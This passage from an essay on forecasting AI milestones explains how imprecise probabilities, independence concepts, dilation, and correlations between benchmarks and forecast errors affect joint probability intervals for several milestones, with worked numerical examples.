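| Only B | [0.06, 0.35] | [0.14, 0.15] |
| Both | [0.15, 0.56] | [0.15, 0.56] |

The chance that only B arrives is now almost exact, although the forecaster knows no more than before about either urn alone. The interval for the chance that both arrive hasn't changed, because the link keeps the low-low and high-high pairs that produce its ends. A link in the opposite direction, with B's unknown balls white whenever A's are red, would leave only the pairs (0.8, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.7), and the interval for both arriving would shrink to [0.24, 0.35]. It helps to check which pairs a link removes before using information about it.

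The linked draws look dependent to anyone who is unsure about the color. A committee member who thinks the seven balls are equally likely to be red or white gives A a probability of 0.65, B 0.50 and both 0.355, which is more than the 0.325 from multiplying the first two. If the member learns that A arrived, they raise B to about 0.55, because a red ball from urn A is some evidence that the seven are red. The unknown pace of progress might link AI milestones as the shared color links the draws, and a common-factor model gives each possible pace an explicit weight.

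The committee's interval for B, however, is still [0.3, 0.7] after A arrives. One member is certain that the seven balls are white and stays at 0.3, and another is certain that they are red and stays at 0.7. Philosophers call it belief inertia when an interval fails to respond to evidence in this way. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) treats it as one of two famous problems with updating credal sets. An unchanged interval is therefore weak evidence that two milestones are unrelated, since every undecided member may have learned something.

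Couso and colleagues give an extreme example of this link, with twenty balls that are either all red or all white. Once you see one drawn ball, you know the color of the other. The draws are still independent in the narrow sense that each possible composition gives a product distribution, which they call independence in the selection. The terms can be confusing because Cozman uses "strong independence" for this weaker condition, which allows links between the urns.

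### When learning makes an interval wider

The other famous problem is dilation, in which the interval for an event gets wider whatever the forecaster learns. Under unknown dependence, she starts with [0.3, 0.7] for B. Whether she learns that A arrived or that it failed, her interval becomes [0, 1], because the draws might always match or never match. Under random set independence, the interval for B widens less, to about [0.21, 0.79] if A arrives and [0.15, 0.85] if it doesn't. In the example with urns B1 and B2, learning about A doesn't change the interval for the second draw, but learning the second color widens the interval for A from [0.5, 0.8] to [0.3, 0.90]. Under epistemic or strong independence, neither interval widens.

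Dilation can also start from an exact probability. If you toss a fair coin and, separately, a coin of completely unknown bias, the chance that they match is exactly 1/2, because the fair coin is equally likely to match or differ from the other coin however it lands. If you then see that the fair coin landed heads, the coins match only if the other coin also landed heads, and the probability of that could be anything in [0, 1]. Seeing tails would have the same effect. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* has a two-coin example with the same jump from 1/2 to [0, 1], and concludes that the first figure seems too precise, or the second too imprecise, or both.

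Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that this loss of precision conflicts with Frank Ramsey and I.J. Good's result that free information is worth having before a decision. A forecaster who assumes nothing about dependence would pay up to 0.3 for a ticket on B today. She also knows that she will pay nothing for it once she learns whether A happened, whichever way it turns out, so she might prefer not to find out.

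*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) describes dilation as unsettling because knowledge seems to shrink as evidence comes in. It adds that imprecise models require a choice of updating rule, and that the opposite effect, in which the interval narrows whatever one learns, should be just as troubling. In the coin example, though, the wide interval seems right, because after we see how the fair coin landed, the only remaining uncertainty is about a coin that nobody knows anything about. The earlier probability of 1/2 was also correct, but it came from averaging over the fair coin's two possible outcomes, and we no longer average once we know which one occurred.

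*Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1993) investigates when dilation occurs, and one necessary condition is easy to derive for A and B. If the forecaster's floor for B drops when A arrives, some member of her committee must then give B less than 0.3. That member gave B at least 0.3 before, so must think A makes B less likely. If the floor also drops when A fails, some member must think A makes B more likely. Dilation therefore requires members who disagree about the direction of the dependence. If the forecaster is confident that neither milestone makes the other less likely, A's arrival can't lower her floor for B, and A's failure can't raise her ceiling.

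### Epistemic or strong?

Couso, Moral and Walley disagreed about which definition of independence is most useful when there is no known random process behind the events. Walley favored epistemic independence or irrelevance, because these have a simple meaning in terms of bets and assume nothing about underlying mechanisms. Couso and Moral thought that strong independence applies as long as causally unrelated physical procedures produce the two outcomes. All three accepted that nobody had yet justified strong independence in terms of bets without assuming underlying random independence.

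De Cooman and colleagues agree with Walley. They argue that strong independence makes sense if there is an ideal exact distribution that satisfies ordinary independence and that the analyst knows only partly. An expert who reports her beliefs usually knows little about any such distribution. She says only that learning about one quantity wouldn't change her beliefs about the other, and they would assume no more than that. Cozman also finds epistemic independence among the most intuitive options and strong independence the hardest to justify, because it starts from product distributions and then admits mixtures of them that aren't products.

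This argument seems persuasive for AI milestones. Someone could count the red balls in an urn, but it is much less clear what would make 0.62 the true probability that a one-off milestone arrives by a deadline. Strong independence nevertheless remains common in practice. *Towards Privacy-Aware Bayesian Networks* (2025) uses credal networks, diagrams of linked variables with a set of probabilities for each variable. It notes that there is no single way to combine these sets and chooses strong independence for practical reasons.

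An older reason for avoiding epistemic independence was a lack of mathematical tools. Before the work of de Cooman and colleagues, the formal definition of a joint model based on it covered only two variables. They extended it to any finite number and proved that there is always a single widest model, the independent natural extension. They also proved that this model factorises. For non-negative payoffs $f$ that depend on some of the variables and any payoffs $g$ that depend on others,

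$$\underline{P}(fg)=\underline{P}\big(f\,\underline{P}(g)\big).$$

The formula means she can price the bet on one group of milestones first, then replace the bet with that price. Suppose she agrees to buy a ticket on B for 0.4, but only if A arrives. Her lower value for the purchase is $0.3-0.4=-0.1$. Because this is a loss, the worst case uses A's upper probability, 0.8, and her lower value for the whole deal is $0.8\times(-0.1)=-0.08$. When both bets have non-negative payoffs, the formula reduces to multiplying their lower bounds. A forecaster who makes only the epistemic judgement about ten milestones may therefore multiply their ten lower probabilities together, and do the same with their ten upper probabilities.

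The theorem has a partial converse. In any joint model that factorises, each single variable is also epistemically independent of the others. The proof for whole groups of variables relies on the assumption that every combination of outcomes has an upper probability above zero, so that at least one committee member thinks it possible. Whether that assumption is necessary was left open. So the product definition and the learning definition lead to the same widest model, although they are not equivalent for credal sets in general. Strong independence gives a narrower model, and de Cooman and colleagues suggest this is because it adds the assumption of an ideal exact distribution.

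That extra assumption makes no difference if either milestone has an exact probability. If the forecaster gave A exactly 0.65 and left B at [0.3, 0.7], epistemic and strong independence would both give [0.44, 0.56] for "both or neither". A must then have probability 0.65 whether or not B arrives, so every committee member has to multiply the probabilities of A and B.

Intervals that start at zero cause a different problem. If her floor for A were zero, A might have probability zero under some member, and calculating that member's probability for B given A would involve dividing by zero. Cozman shows that skipping such cases has absurd results, because a variable whose outcomes could each have probability zero would then count as irrelevant to everything. De Cooman and Miranda (2012), in *Irrelevant and Independent Natural Extension for Sets of Desirable Gambles*, avoid the division by defining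 independence on the set of bets a person would accept.

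## Do AI milestones arrive together?

The forecaster can multiply her bounds for A and B if learning that A had arrived would leave her interval for B unchanged. A correlation between test scores does not determine whether this holds for AI milestones, though many people doubt that it does because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others.

It helps to distinguish three correlations. Scores on two benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) can be correlated across models, so that a model that scores high on one usually scores high on the other. The arrivals of two milestones, A and B, can be correlated, so that A is more likely to come by the deadline in futures where B does. Forecasting errors can also be correlated, so that someone who expected A too late probably expected B too late as well. A joint forecast is about arrivals, but nobody can observe the futures that didn't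 happen. Errors in past forecasts are useful because they at least show whether surprises came together.

Correlated scores aren't enough to determine how likely two milestones are to arrive together. Suppose the best score on test X will rise by either 5 or 10 points a year for three years, and so will the best score on test Y. One milestone is a gain of 20 points on X in that time, and the other is the same gain on Y, so each arrives only at the faster rate. If two separate coin tosses decide the two rates, the chance of both milestones is 0.25. If one toss decides both rates, the chance is 0.5. In either case, both scores rise in a straight line, so the correlation between them across each year's best models is exactly 1.

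### How much one factor explains

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organization Epoch AI publishes. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which fill about a fifth of the full table of models and benchmarks. Each model $m$ gets a single number for its capability, $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ gets a difficulty, $D_b$, and a slope, $\alpha_b$. The predicted score is

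$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer then picks all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once to bring the predictions as close as possible to the real scores. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one older benchmark to 0 and its slope to 1.

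The paper assumes from the start that one number per model is enough, but says this is not strictly true. The fit is still good, with an average $R^2$ of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. $R^2$ measures how much of the variation in scores the predictions capture. Because the curve also has a separate difficulty and slope for every benchmark, this figure is not the share of variance that one factor explains.

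Factor analysis and the related principal component analysis measure that share more directly, by finding the weighted combination of benchmarks that accounts for as much of the difference between models as possible. The results vary a lot. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that one component explains 90% of the variance for 19 models on five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found almost 70% for another collection of scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which filled in missing scores with estimates, found only about half in the data behind the capabilities index. *CogBattery* (2026), which used cognitive tasks of the kind that psychologists give to people,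 found 39%.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) summarizes an older analysis of 29 models that found three factors, the largest of which accounted for just 33% of the variance the tests shared. Anyone who quotes a single percentage for "general capability" should therefore name the tests and models it came from.

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The correlation was nearly as high for benchmarks from different categories (0.68) as for those from the same category (0.79). But Epoch AI warns that including models released years apart raises these correlations, because the newer models score higher on almost any test.

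Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tried to remove this effect. He used the 96 model configurations on a July 2026 public leaderboard that had scores on all twelve of his benchmarks. One component explained 79.4% of the variance. He then subtracted from each score the part predicted by the model's release date. In a three-factor analysis, the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With so few configurations, the size of this drop is very uncertain, and its 95% range includes zero. Zhu also points out that the subtraction removes real progress, since later models have better data and algorithms.

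Krakauer's results suggest that the factor may be weakening. On a battery of four benchmarks, one component explained 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024. It explained 64% among models released from September 2024 on, when reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) began to appear. But this last group has only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm a second factor.

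### Common causes and common brakes

Epoch AI offers two possible reasons why one factor explains so much. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it gets better results everywhere. In the "contingent" world, each ability has to be improved separately, but developers pay to improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look about the same in either world.

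The forecaster has reason to expect positive dependence between milestones A and B in either world, though the causes differ. In the deep world, a discovery that brings A forward also brings B forward. In the contingent world, the discovery might not affect B, but a fall in investment would still delay both. Epoch AI expects broad improvement to continue only while growth and investment let developers keep paying for it.

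A single model can reach several AI milestones at once. In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3 and reported scores of about 72% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, and 24% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The previous best scores were 55% and 2%. If someone had made separate forecasts for 70% on SWE-bench Verified and 15% on FrontierMath, both milestones would have arrived with that announcement. o3 scored lower on FrontierMath in Epoch AI's own tests, at around 18.7%, but that is still above 15%. Milestones that depend on the same model can also miss a deadline together if the company releases it a month late.

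Some evidence suggests a shared change of pace over a longer period. Ho and colleagues found that the growth rate of the best models' capability nearly doubled after April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures the time horizon of models, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. Growth in the time horizon also seemed to speed up around the same time, with the doubling time falling from about seven months to four.

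The two measures are suggestive evidence of a common acceleration in 2024, but the forecaster shouldn't count them as two independent findings. *General capability* cautions that both may share a measurement artifact, because people design benchmarks with current models in mind. The method that Ho and colleagues used to detect accelerations also falsely detected one in 38% of simulated histories in which the pace never changed.

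Shared measurement can link two milestones. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) assembled a sample of public evidence about AI progress, in which 52 of the 71 quantitative results came from METR's time-horizon program. Costa warns that shared tasks and scoring choices can produce correlated errors. If both milestones depend on METR's figures, a flaw in its tasks could make both appear to arrive, or neither.

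Computing power and better algorithms are the most obvious common causes, and Ho and colleagues roughly estimate their effects. The best models gain about 0.55 units a year. If the computing power used for training stopped growing, they estimate that better algorithms alone would add around 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. A milestone 1.1 units away would then take nearly four years instead of two, and every other milestone that depends on general capability would be delayed in the same proportion. The delays could be longer still, since researchers also need computing power to find better algorithms.

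The use of AI in AI research could make some milestones much more strongly correlated. In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research and development by the end of the year, and a 5% chance of AI that outperforms the best human expert in every field. Multiplying these gives a 0.5% chance of both. But she also wrote that the second milestone would most likely come about through the first. If that path accounts for more than half of her 5%, she should give both more than a 2.5% chance, which is over five times the product. She described her two most extreme milestones, AI that could sustain itself without humans and an unrecoverable loss of human control, as depending mainly on the same chain of events.

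A common slowdown can also delay several milestones together. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, expect growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow. Pauses in training, like those of 2026, delay any milestone that needs the next model. They matter less for a milestone that needs only better software around an existing model, so even an industry-wide slowdown may delay one milestone and barely affect another.

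A common cause creates dependence between forecasts only to the extent that the forecaster is unsure about it. If she knew exactly how much computing power developers would have each year, she would learn nothing new about computing power from the arrival of milestone A, so she would have no reason on that basis to change her forecast for milestone B.

### What pulls milestones apart

After removing the main component from its benchmark data, Epoch AI found a second one that was only borderline significant. Models that score high on it are good at agentic tasks, in which a system carries out many steps with tools, but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the author's recognized this as a description of Anthropic's Claude models, and the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude. Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the scores that their index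 predicts badly. Claude models did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified and worse than expected on GeoBench, an image-based test on which Google's Gemini models did better than expected.

Anthropic concentrated on coding, and its models didn't turn out exceptional at mathematics, where it made no similar effort. Epoch AI takes this as a bit of evidence for the contingent world. If general ability carried over completely, Anthropic's focus wouldn't have mattered.

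Competition for resources could produce negative dependence between milestones. Suppose a company can afford only one specialized training effort this year and must choose between A and B. The one it chooses becomes more likely, and the other becomes less likely. Uncertainty about the total budget therefore creates positive dependence between the two milestones, while uncertainty about how the company will divide it creates negative dependence.

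The effect of specialization also depends on how the question is worded. Most AI milestones count as reached when any company's system reaches them, so one company could achieve A while a competitor achieves B, and specialization would do little to lower the chance of both. If one system must achieve both, the trade-off is much harder to avoid. A forecaster should settle which case applies before considering how A and B depend on each other.

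### Errors in the 2025 survey

At the end of 2024, the publication AI Digest invited people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most of the 421 respondents were early in their careers in AI, and half of all respondents expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. The respondents' median forecasts for five benchmarks were as follows.

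| Benchmark | Best score when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the medians were almost exact, two were clearly too low and one was too high. Four of the five outcomes were above their medians, but at least four of five fair coins will land the same way 37.5% of the time, so the table is weak evidence either way about whether the errors are correlated.

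Some respondents thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on Cybench because a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny. Epoch AI thinks this assumption also explains a small part of why respondents underestimated the rise in OpenAI's rating for biological and similar risks. A forecaster who relies on the same assumption for two questions should allow for being wrong on both at once.

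Outside the benchmarks, the forecasts erred in opposite directions. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Respondents expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Cotra, who came third in the survey, made a different mix of errors, overestimating nearly every benchmark and underestimating revenue by almost half.

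Some respondents added a range that they were 80% confident would contain the result. For Cybench, 70% of the 130 ranges contained it, and for revenue, 58% of 111 did. Everyone answering a question was predicting the same number, so if revenue grows faster than almost anyone thought possible, most of the revenue ranges miss together. Revenue therefore provides only one observation for judging whether errors on different questions are related, despite its 111 ranges.

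A broader review by Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concludes that superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events), AI experts and the public all expected too little from the previous 18 months, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. That suggests the first three groups shared an error. But Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress was slower than predicted in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025. They estimated that progress on its quantitative predictions for 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the estimate to about 75%. The direction of the surprise depends on what the forecaster expected. For her joint interval, it matters more whether A and B tend to surprise her in the same direction.

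### Three risk levels that all rose

The survey also asked about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own scheme for rating dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, 30% that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, and 65% that the rating for model autonomy would rise from low to medium. All three happened. (A fourth question, on persuasion, had no result because OpenAI removed that category.)

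Multiplying the three probabilities, which assumes the rises are independent, gives about a 0.12 chance of all three happening together. The Fréchet bounds, which allow for any dependence, are 0 and 0.30. All three rises together were therefore unlikely under independence, and less likely than not even under the strongest possible dependence.

The result modestly supports, but does not prove, that the three events were dependent. It is about 2.6 times (0.30/0.117) as likely under perfect dependence as under independence. Someone who thought the two equally plausible beforehand, and considered nothing else, would move to about 72% for perfect dependence.

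The medians may also have been too low. If each rating had a 90% chance of rising and the three were independent, all of them would rise 73% of the time. This makes the result much more likely than it would be under the survey's medians, even with perfect dependence. We can't separate these explanations using a single outcome, because it doesn't show how often the three ratings would rise together.

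You would need about 30 comparable sets of three questions, with separate probabilities you trusted, to tell a rate of 0.12 from one of 0.30 with reasonable confidence. The sets would also have to be independent of one another, which is hard to arrange because sets from the same year share that year's pace of progress. In this case, a single company also made all three ratings, and it could have raised them together because it had decided to be more cautious in general, without any common change in what the models can do.

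### Ten predictions for 2026

One set of Cotra's January predictions seems designed for comparing fields. In each of five fields, she chose one task she was about 80% sure AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 and a harder one she gave about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence (2026) published her provisional scoring as of 13 August, and she relied heavily on two AI models to produce it.

| Field | About 80% | Status in August | About 20% | Status in August |
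|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game play | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding with 100 guests | Clearly not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Not shown, but on track | Make a festival-standard film of over ten minutes | Not done |
| Game design | Make a basic visual novel | Probably done | Make a much better game | Not done |
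| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

She judged mathematics to be well ahead of her predictions, the two game fields a bit ahead, and logistics and video roughly on track. Overall, she thought milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The paper milestone is ambiguous because AI systems had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions, but several people doubted that the systems could explain the results well enough to write the paper unaided. She attributed the lack of AI-planned weddings to poor reliability and judgment, which matter less in mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof.

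Cotra said in January that she expected about four of the five easier tasks to be done. This doesn't show how dependent she thought the tasks were, because dependence doesn't change the expected number. If each task has a 0.8 chance of being done and the tasks are independent, the chance that all five are done is about 0.33. If they are perfectly dependent, there is a 0.8 chance that all five are done and a 0.2 chance that none are. Perfect dependence rules out a mixed result when the tasks have equal probabilities. So if the mathematics paper counts as done at the end of the year and the wedding doesn't, the two weren't perfectly dependent, though progress on them may still have been substantially correlated.

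The two tasks within a field can overlap. Cotra describes the longer film as more or less including the shorter video, so the chance of both is the chance of the harder one, 20%, as with two score thresholds on one test. Multiplying the two tasks' probabilities would wrongly give 16%.

Cotra's own updates show how a forecaster might use an early surprise. In January, her median forecast for the longest METR time horizon by the end of the year was 24 hours. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, up from about five for the previous leader, with an uncertainty range of about 5 to 66 hours. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts much too conservative and guessed that the longest time horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year. The surprise also affected her forecast for the full automation of AI research.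 Other forecasters had told her that 10% was a bit high, but she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that it now seemed about right again.

By August she was more careful about changing her forecast for one milestone because another had surprised her. Her easier milestones had mostly come sooner than she expected, but she didn't think this meant she had to raise her probabilities for the extreme ones. She had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI systems.

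## How can partial knowledge of dependence narrow the joint interval?

The evidence that AI milestones share causes doesn't tell the forecaster how often A and B in particular would arrive together. She can still use it, because even a vague judgement about dependence narrows the joint interval. Suppose she is confident only that A's arrival wouldn't make B less likely. This is positive dependence, and it means that the chance of both milestones is at least the product of their probabilities. The ceiling stays where it was, since perfect dependence is also positive. For exact probabilities $a$ and $b$, the chance of both lies in

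$$[\,ab,\;\min(a,b)\,],$$

and her intervals for A and B turn this into [0.15, 0.70].

Ferson and colleagues take the rule from Williamson, who suggested that an analyst may know the direction of the dependence between two events without knowing its strength. If a company had to choose between pursuing A and pursuing B, the forecaster might judge that A's arrival couldn't make B more likely, and her interval would then be [0, 0.56]. Assuming positive dependence raises the lower bound and assuming negative dependence lowers the upper bound, so if she gets the sign wrong, she cuts off the end of the interval she should have kept.

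### Three or more milestones

With three or more milestones, positive dependence between every pair does not guarantee that the joint probability is at least the product of the individual probabilities. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins. Milestone A arrives if the first lands heads, B arrives if the second lands heads, and C arrives if exactly one of them does. Each milestone has probability 1/2, and each pair arrives together with probability 1/4, so every pair is independent. But all three can never arrive together, because two heads rule out C, so the joint probability is 0 while the product is 1/8. If C instead arrives when the coins match, every pair is still independent, but all three arrive together with probability 1/4.

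Positive dependence between pairs does give a floor, just a lower one. Take the least likely of $n$ milestones and call its probability $p_1$. If it arrives, each of the others still has at least its own probability, and the Fréchet lower bound applies to them. The chance of all $n$ is therefore at least

$$\max\Big(0,\;p_1\Big(\sum_{i=2}^{n}p_i-(n-2)\Big)\Big).$$

Ramachandra and Natarajan (2020) prove in *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* that no higher floor is possible even when every pair is exactly independent. The table compares this floor with the one for unknown dependence and with the product.

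| Milestones | Probability of each | Unknown dependence | Positive dependence in every pair | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.35 |

For three likely milestones the loss is small, but for ten the product is almost four times the lower bound that the pairs support. Checking larger groups may not help. Ramachandra and Natarajan cite a proof by Benjamini and colleagues which implies that ten milestones with the same probability, 1/2 or less, could have no chance of all arriving even if every set of nine is independent.

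The product of the milestones' separate probabilities is a valid lower bound on their joint probability if no milestone becomes less likely once any number of the others have arrived. The forecaster can then multiply through the list one milestone at a time, and each factor will be at least that milestone's own probability. The coin example fails this condition because the probability of C drops from 1/2 to 0 once both A and B have occurred. Real AI milestones are unlikely to behave this way, but she should still judge explicitly whether the condition holds, because judgements about pairs of milestones don't establish it.

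### Putting a number on the correlation

If she has some idea how strong the dependence is, she can express it as a correlation. Imagine a long list of equally likely futures. One column has a 1 for each future in which A arrives and a 0 for each in which it doesn't, and a second column does the same for B. The correlation between the two events is the ordinary correlation coefficient $r$ between these columns. Ferson and colleagues, who take this definition from Lucas, rearrange it to get

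$$P(A\text{ and }B)=ab+r\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}.$$

When $r=0$, the joint probability is the product of the two separate probabilities. For two events with known probabilities, $r$ fully determines the joint probability, although a single number can't always capture how two uncertain quantities are related.

The catch is that $r$ can't always reach 1 or −1. It has to keep the conjunction within the Fréchet bounds, so

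$$\frac{\max(0,a+b-1)-ab}{\sqrt{a(1-a)b(1-b)}}\;\le\; r\;\le\;\frac{\min(a,b)-ab}{\sqrt{a(1-a)b(1-b)}}.$$

The committee member who gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.3 expects A to arrive in eight of ten equally likely futures and B in three. If B's three futures all fall among A's eight, dependence is perfect, but the correlation is only 0.33. Putting $r=0.6$ into the formula would give a probability of 0.35 for both milestones, which is impossible because it exceeds the probability of B alone.

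Ferson and colleagues also describe an alternative scale for the correlation between events, the Frank model, which accepts every value from −1 to 1. For events with probabilities of 0.29 and 0.22, whose product is 0.064, a correlation of 0.2 gives a joint probability of 0.101 on Lucas's scale and 0.070 on Frank's. Anyone who reports a correlation between milestones should say which scale it is on.

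The forecaster probably can't name an exact $r$. Ferson and Kreinovich (2006), in *Modeling Correlation and Dependence Among Intervals*, suggest using an interval for an uncertain correlation and collecting every result that values in that interval would produce. They were writing about dependence between quantities known only as intervals, but the same approach works here. If she puts $r$ between 0.2 and 0.6, then for a member with probabilities of 0.65 for A and 0.5 for B, A's arrival would raise B's probability to between 0.57 and 0.72. The lowest chance of both comes from $a=0.5$, $b=0.3$ and $r=0.2$, and the highest from $a=0.8$, $b=0.7$ and $r=0.6$. Both combinations respect the limits on $r$, so the joint interval is about [0.20, 0.67].

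That isn't much narrower than the [0.15, 0.70] she got from the sign alone. Even if she knew $r$ was exactly 0.4, the interval would be [0.24, 0.63]. Most of the remaining width comes from her uncertainty about A and B separately, so once she is sure of the sign, more research on either milestone may help more than a better estimate of $r$. She also can't use the correlation between benchmark scores as $r$, because $r$ describes arrivals.

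### When one milestone implies another

If reaching the harder milestone implies reaching the easier one, as with two score thresholds on one test, the probability of reaching both is the probability of reaching the harder one. So if B implies A, the joint interval is B's own interval, [0.30, 0.70], which matches the rule for perfect dependence.

Now suppose instead that A implies B, so A is the harder milestone. A can't be more likely than B, whose probability is at most 0.7, so her upper bound of 0.8 for A is too high. B can't be less likely than A, whose probability is at least 0.5, so her lower bound of 0.3 for B is too low. Correcting both bounds gives [0.5, 0.7] for A, for B and for the conjunction. The rule for perfect dependence would have given [0.3, 0.7] for the conjunction, because it uses the original intervals without these corrections.

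An entailment can therefore improve the separate forecasts as well as the joint one. It can also reveal a mistake. If she had given A [0.5, 0.8] and B [0.2, 0.4], her intervals would be inconsistent with A implying B, since A would then have to be no more probable than B.

### One pace behind five milestones

A common-factor model extends the linked-urn example, in which one unknown fact affects two draws, by giving each possible state of the shared fact a probability. In an invented example, AI progress over the period is either fast or slow. Each of five milestones has a 0.9 chance of arriving in time if progress is fast and a 0.3 chance if it is slow, and the five are independent given the pace. The forecaster gives fast progress a probability $q$ somewhere in [0.4, 0.7].

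The chance of any one milestone is

$$0.9q+0.3(1-q)=0.3+0.6q,$$

which runs from 0.54 to 0.72. The chance of all five is

$$0.9^5q+0.3^5(1-q)\approx 0.590q+0.002(1-q),$$

which runs from 0.24 to 0.41. Almost all of this comes from the fast futures, since five milestones in a row at 0.3 is very unlikely.

A colleague who saw only the five intervals of [0.54, 0.72] and multiplied them would get [0.05, 0.19]. The whole of that interval lies below the whole of the correct one. The two drift apart as milestones are added:

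| Milestones | Common factor | Product of the intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.54, 0.72] | [0.54, 0.72] |
| 2 | [0.38, 0.59] | [0.29, 0.52] |
| 3 | [0.31, 0.52] | [0.16, 0.37] |
| 4 | [0.27, 0.46] | [0.09, 0.27] |
| 5 | [0.24, 0.41] | [0.05, 0.19] |

The dependence behind this is not extreme. On Lucas's scale, the correlation between any two of the milestones is between 0.35 and 0.39.

Giving wide intervals for individual milestones does not allow for errors like this. The width of each interval covers doubt about that milestone's own chance, not about how the milestones are related. For the multiplied interval to reach 0.41, the forecaster would have to raise the upper bound for every milestone to 0.84, although no member of her committee gives any of them more than 0.72.

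The milestones might not be independent even once the pace is settled. Without that assumption, we can still bound the probability that all five arrive. In a fast future, each milestone has a 0.1 probability of not arriving, so all five arrive with probability at least 0.5. In a slow future, the lower bound is zero. The joint interval becomes [0.20, 0.72], whose lower bound is still just above the colleague's upper bound of 0.19.

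The result is more sensitive to the figures of 0.9 and 0.3. If these are only known to lie in [0.85, 0.95] and [0.2, 0.4], the common-factor interval is [0.18, 0.54] and the multiplied one is [0.02, 0.30]. These overlap, so a reader can no longer see the error in multiplying by comparing the two intervals. Multiplying is still wrong, because every committee member's figure for all five is higher than the product of that member's five separate figures.

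A model like this also avoids the problem in the coins and exclusive-or example. If fast progress makes every milestone more likely, and nothing else connects them, the probability that any group of them all happen is at least the product of their separate probabilities.

### Using one uncertain quantity several times

The colleague's mistake is to treat each milestone as if it had its own pace of progress. The product therefore includes futures in which the field moves fast for the first milestone, slowly for the second and fast again for the third. Multiplying the probabilities would be wrong even without intervals. If $q$ were exactly 0.55, each milestone would have a probability of 0.63, and multiplying five of them would give 0.10 instead of the correct 0.33.

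A single formula can also use one quantity twice, as the formula for "at least one milestone" did. Putting [0.4, 0.7] for $q$ and [0.3, 0.6] for $1-q$ into $0.9q+0.3(1-q)$ gives [0.45, 0.81] for each milestone, which is twice as wide as it should be. Rewriting the formula as $0.3+0.6q$, which uses $q$ only once, gives the correct interval of [0.54, 0.72].

The correlation formula is harder to rewrite, because $a$ and $b$ each appear three times. Evaluating it step by step with [0.5, 0.8] for A, [0.3, 0.7] for B and [0.2, 0.6] for the correlation gives [0.17, 0.83] for the probability of both milestones, though this can't exceed 0.7, the upper limit for B alone. One general remedy, which Ferson and colleagues call subinterval reconstitution, is to cut the uncertain range into pieces, do the calculation on each piece and join up the results. Cutting [0.4, 0.7] into three equal parts narrows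 the [0.45, 0.81] above to [0.51, 0.75], and finer cuts bring it as close as one likes to [0.54, 0.72]. The result is never too narrow. Trying random values from inside the intervals can give a range that is too narrow, because the sample may miss the extremes.

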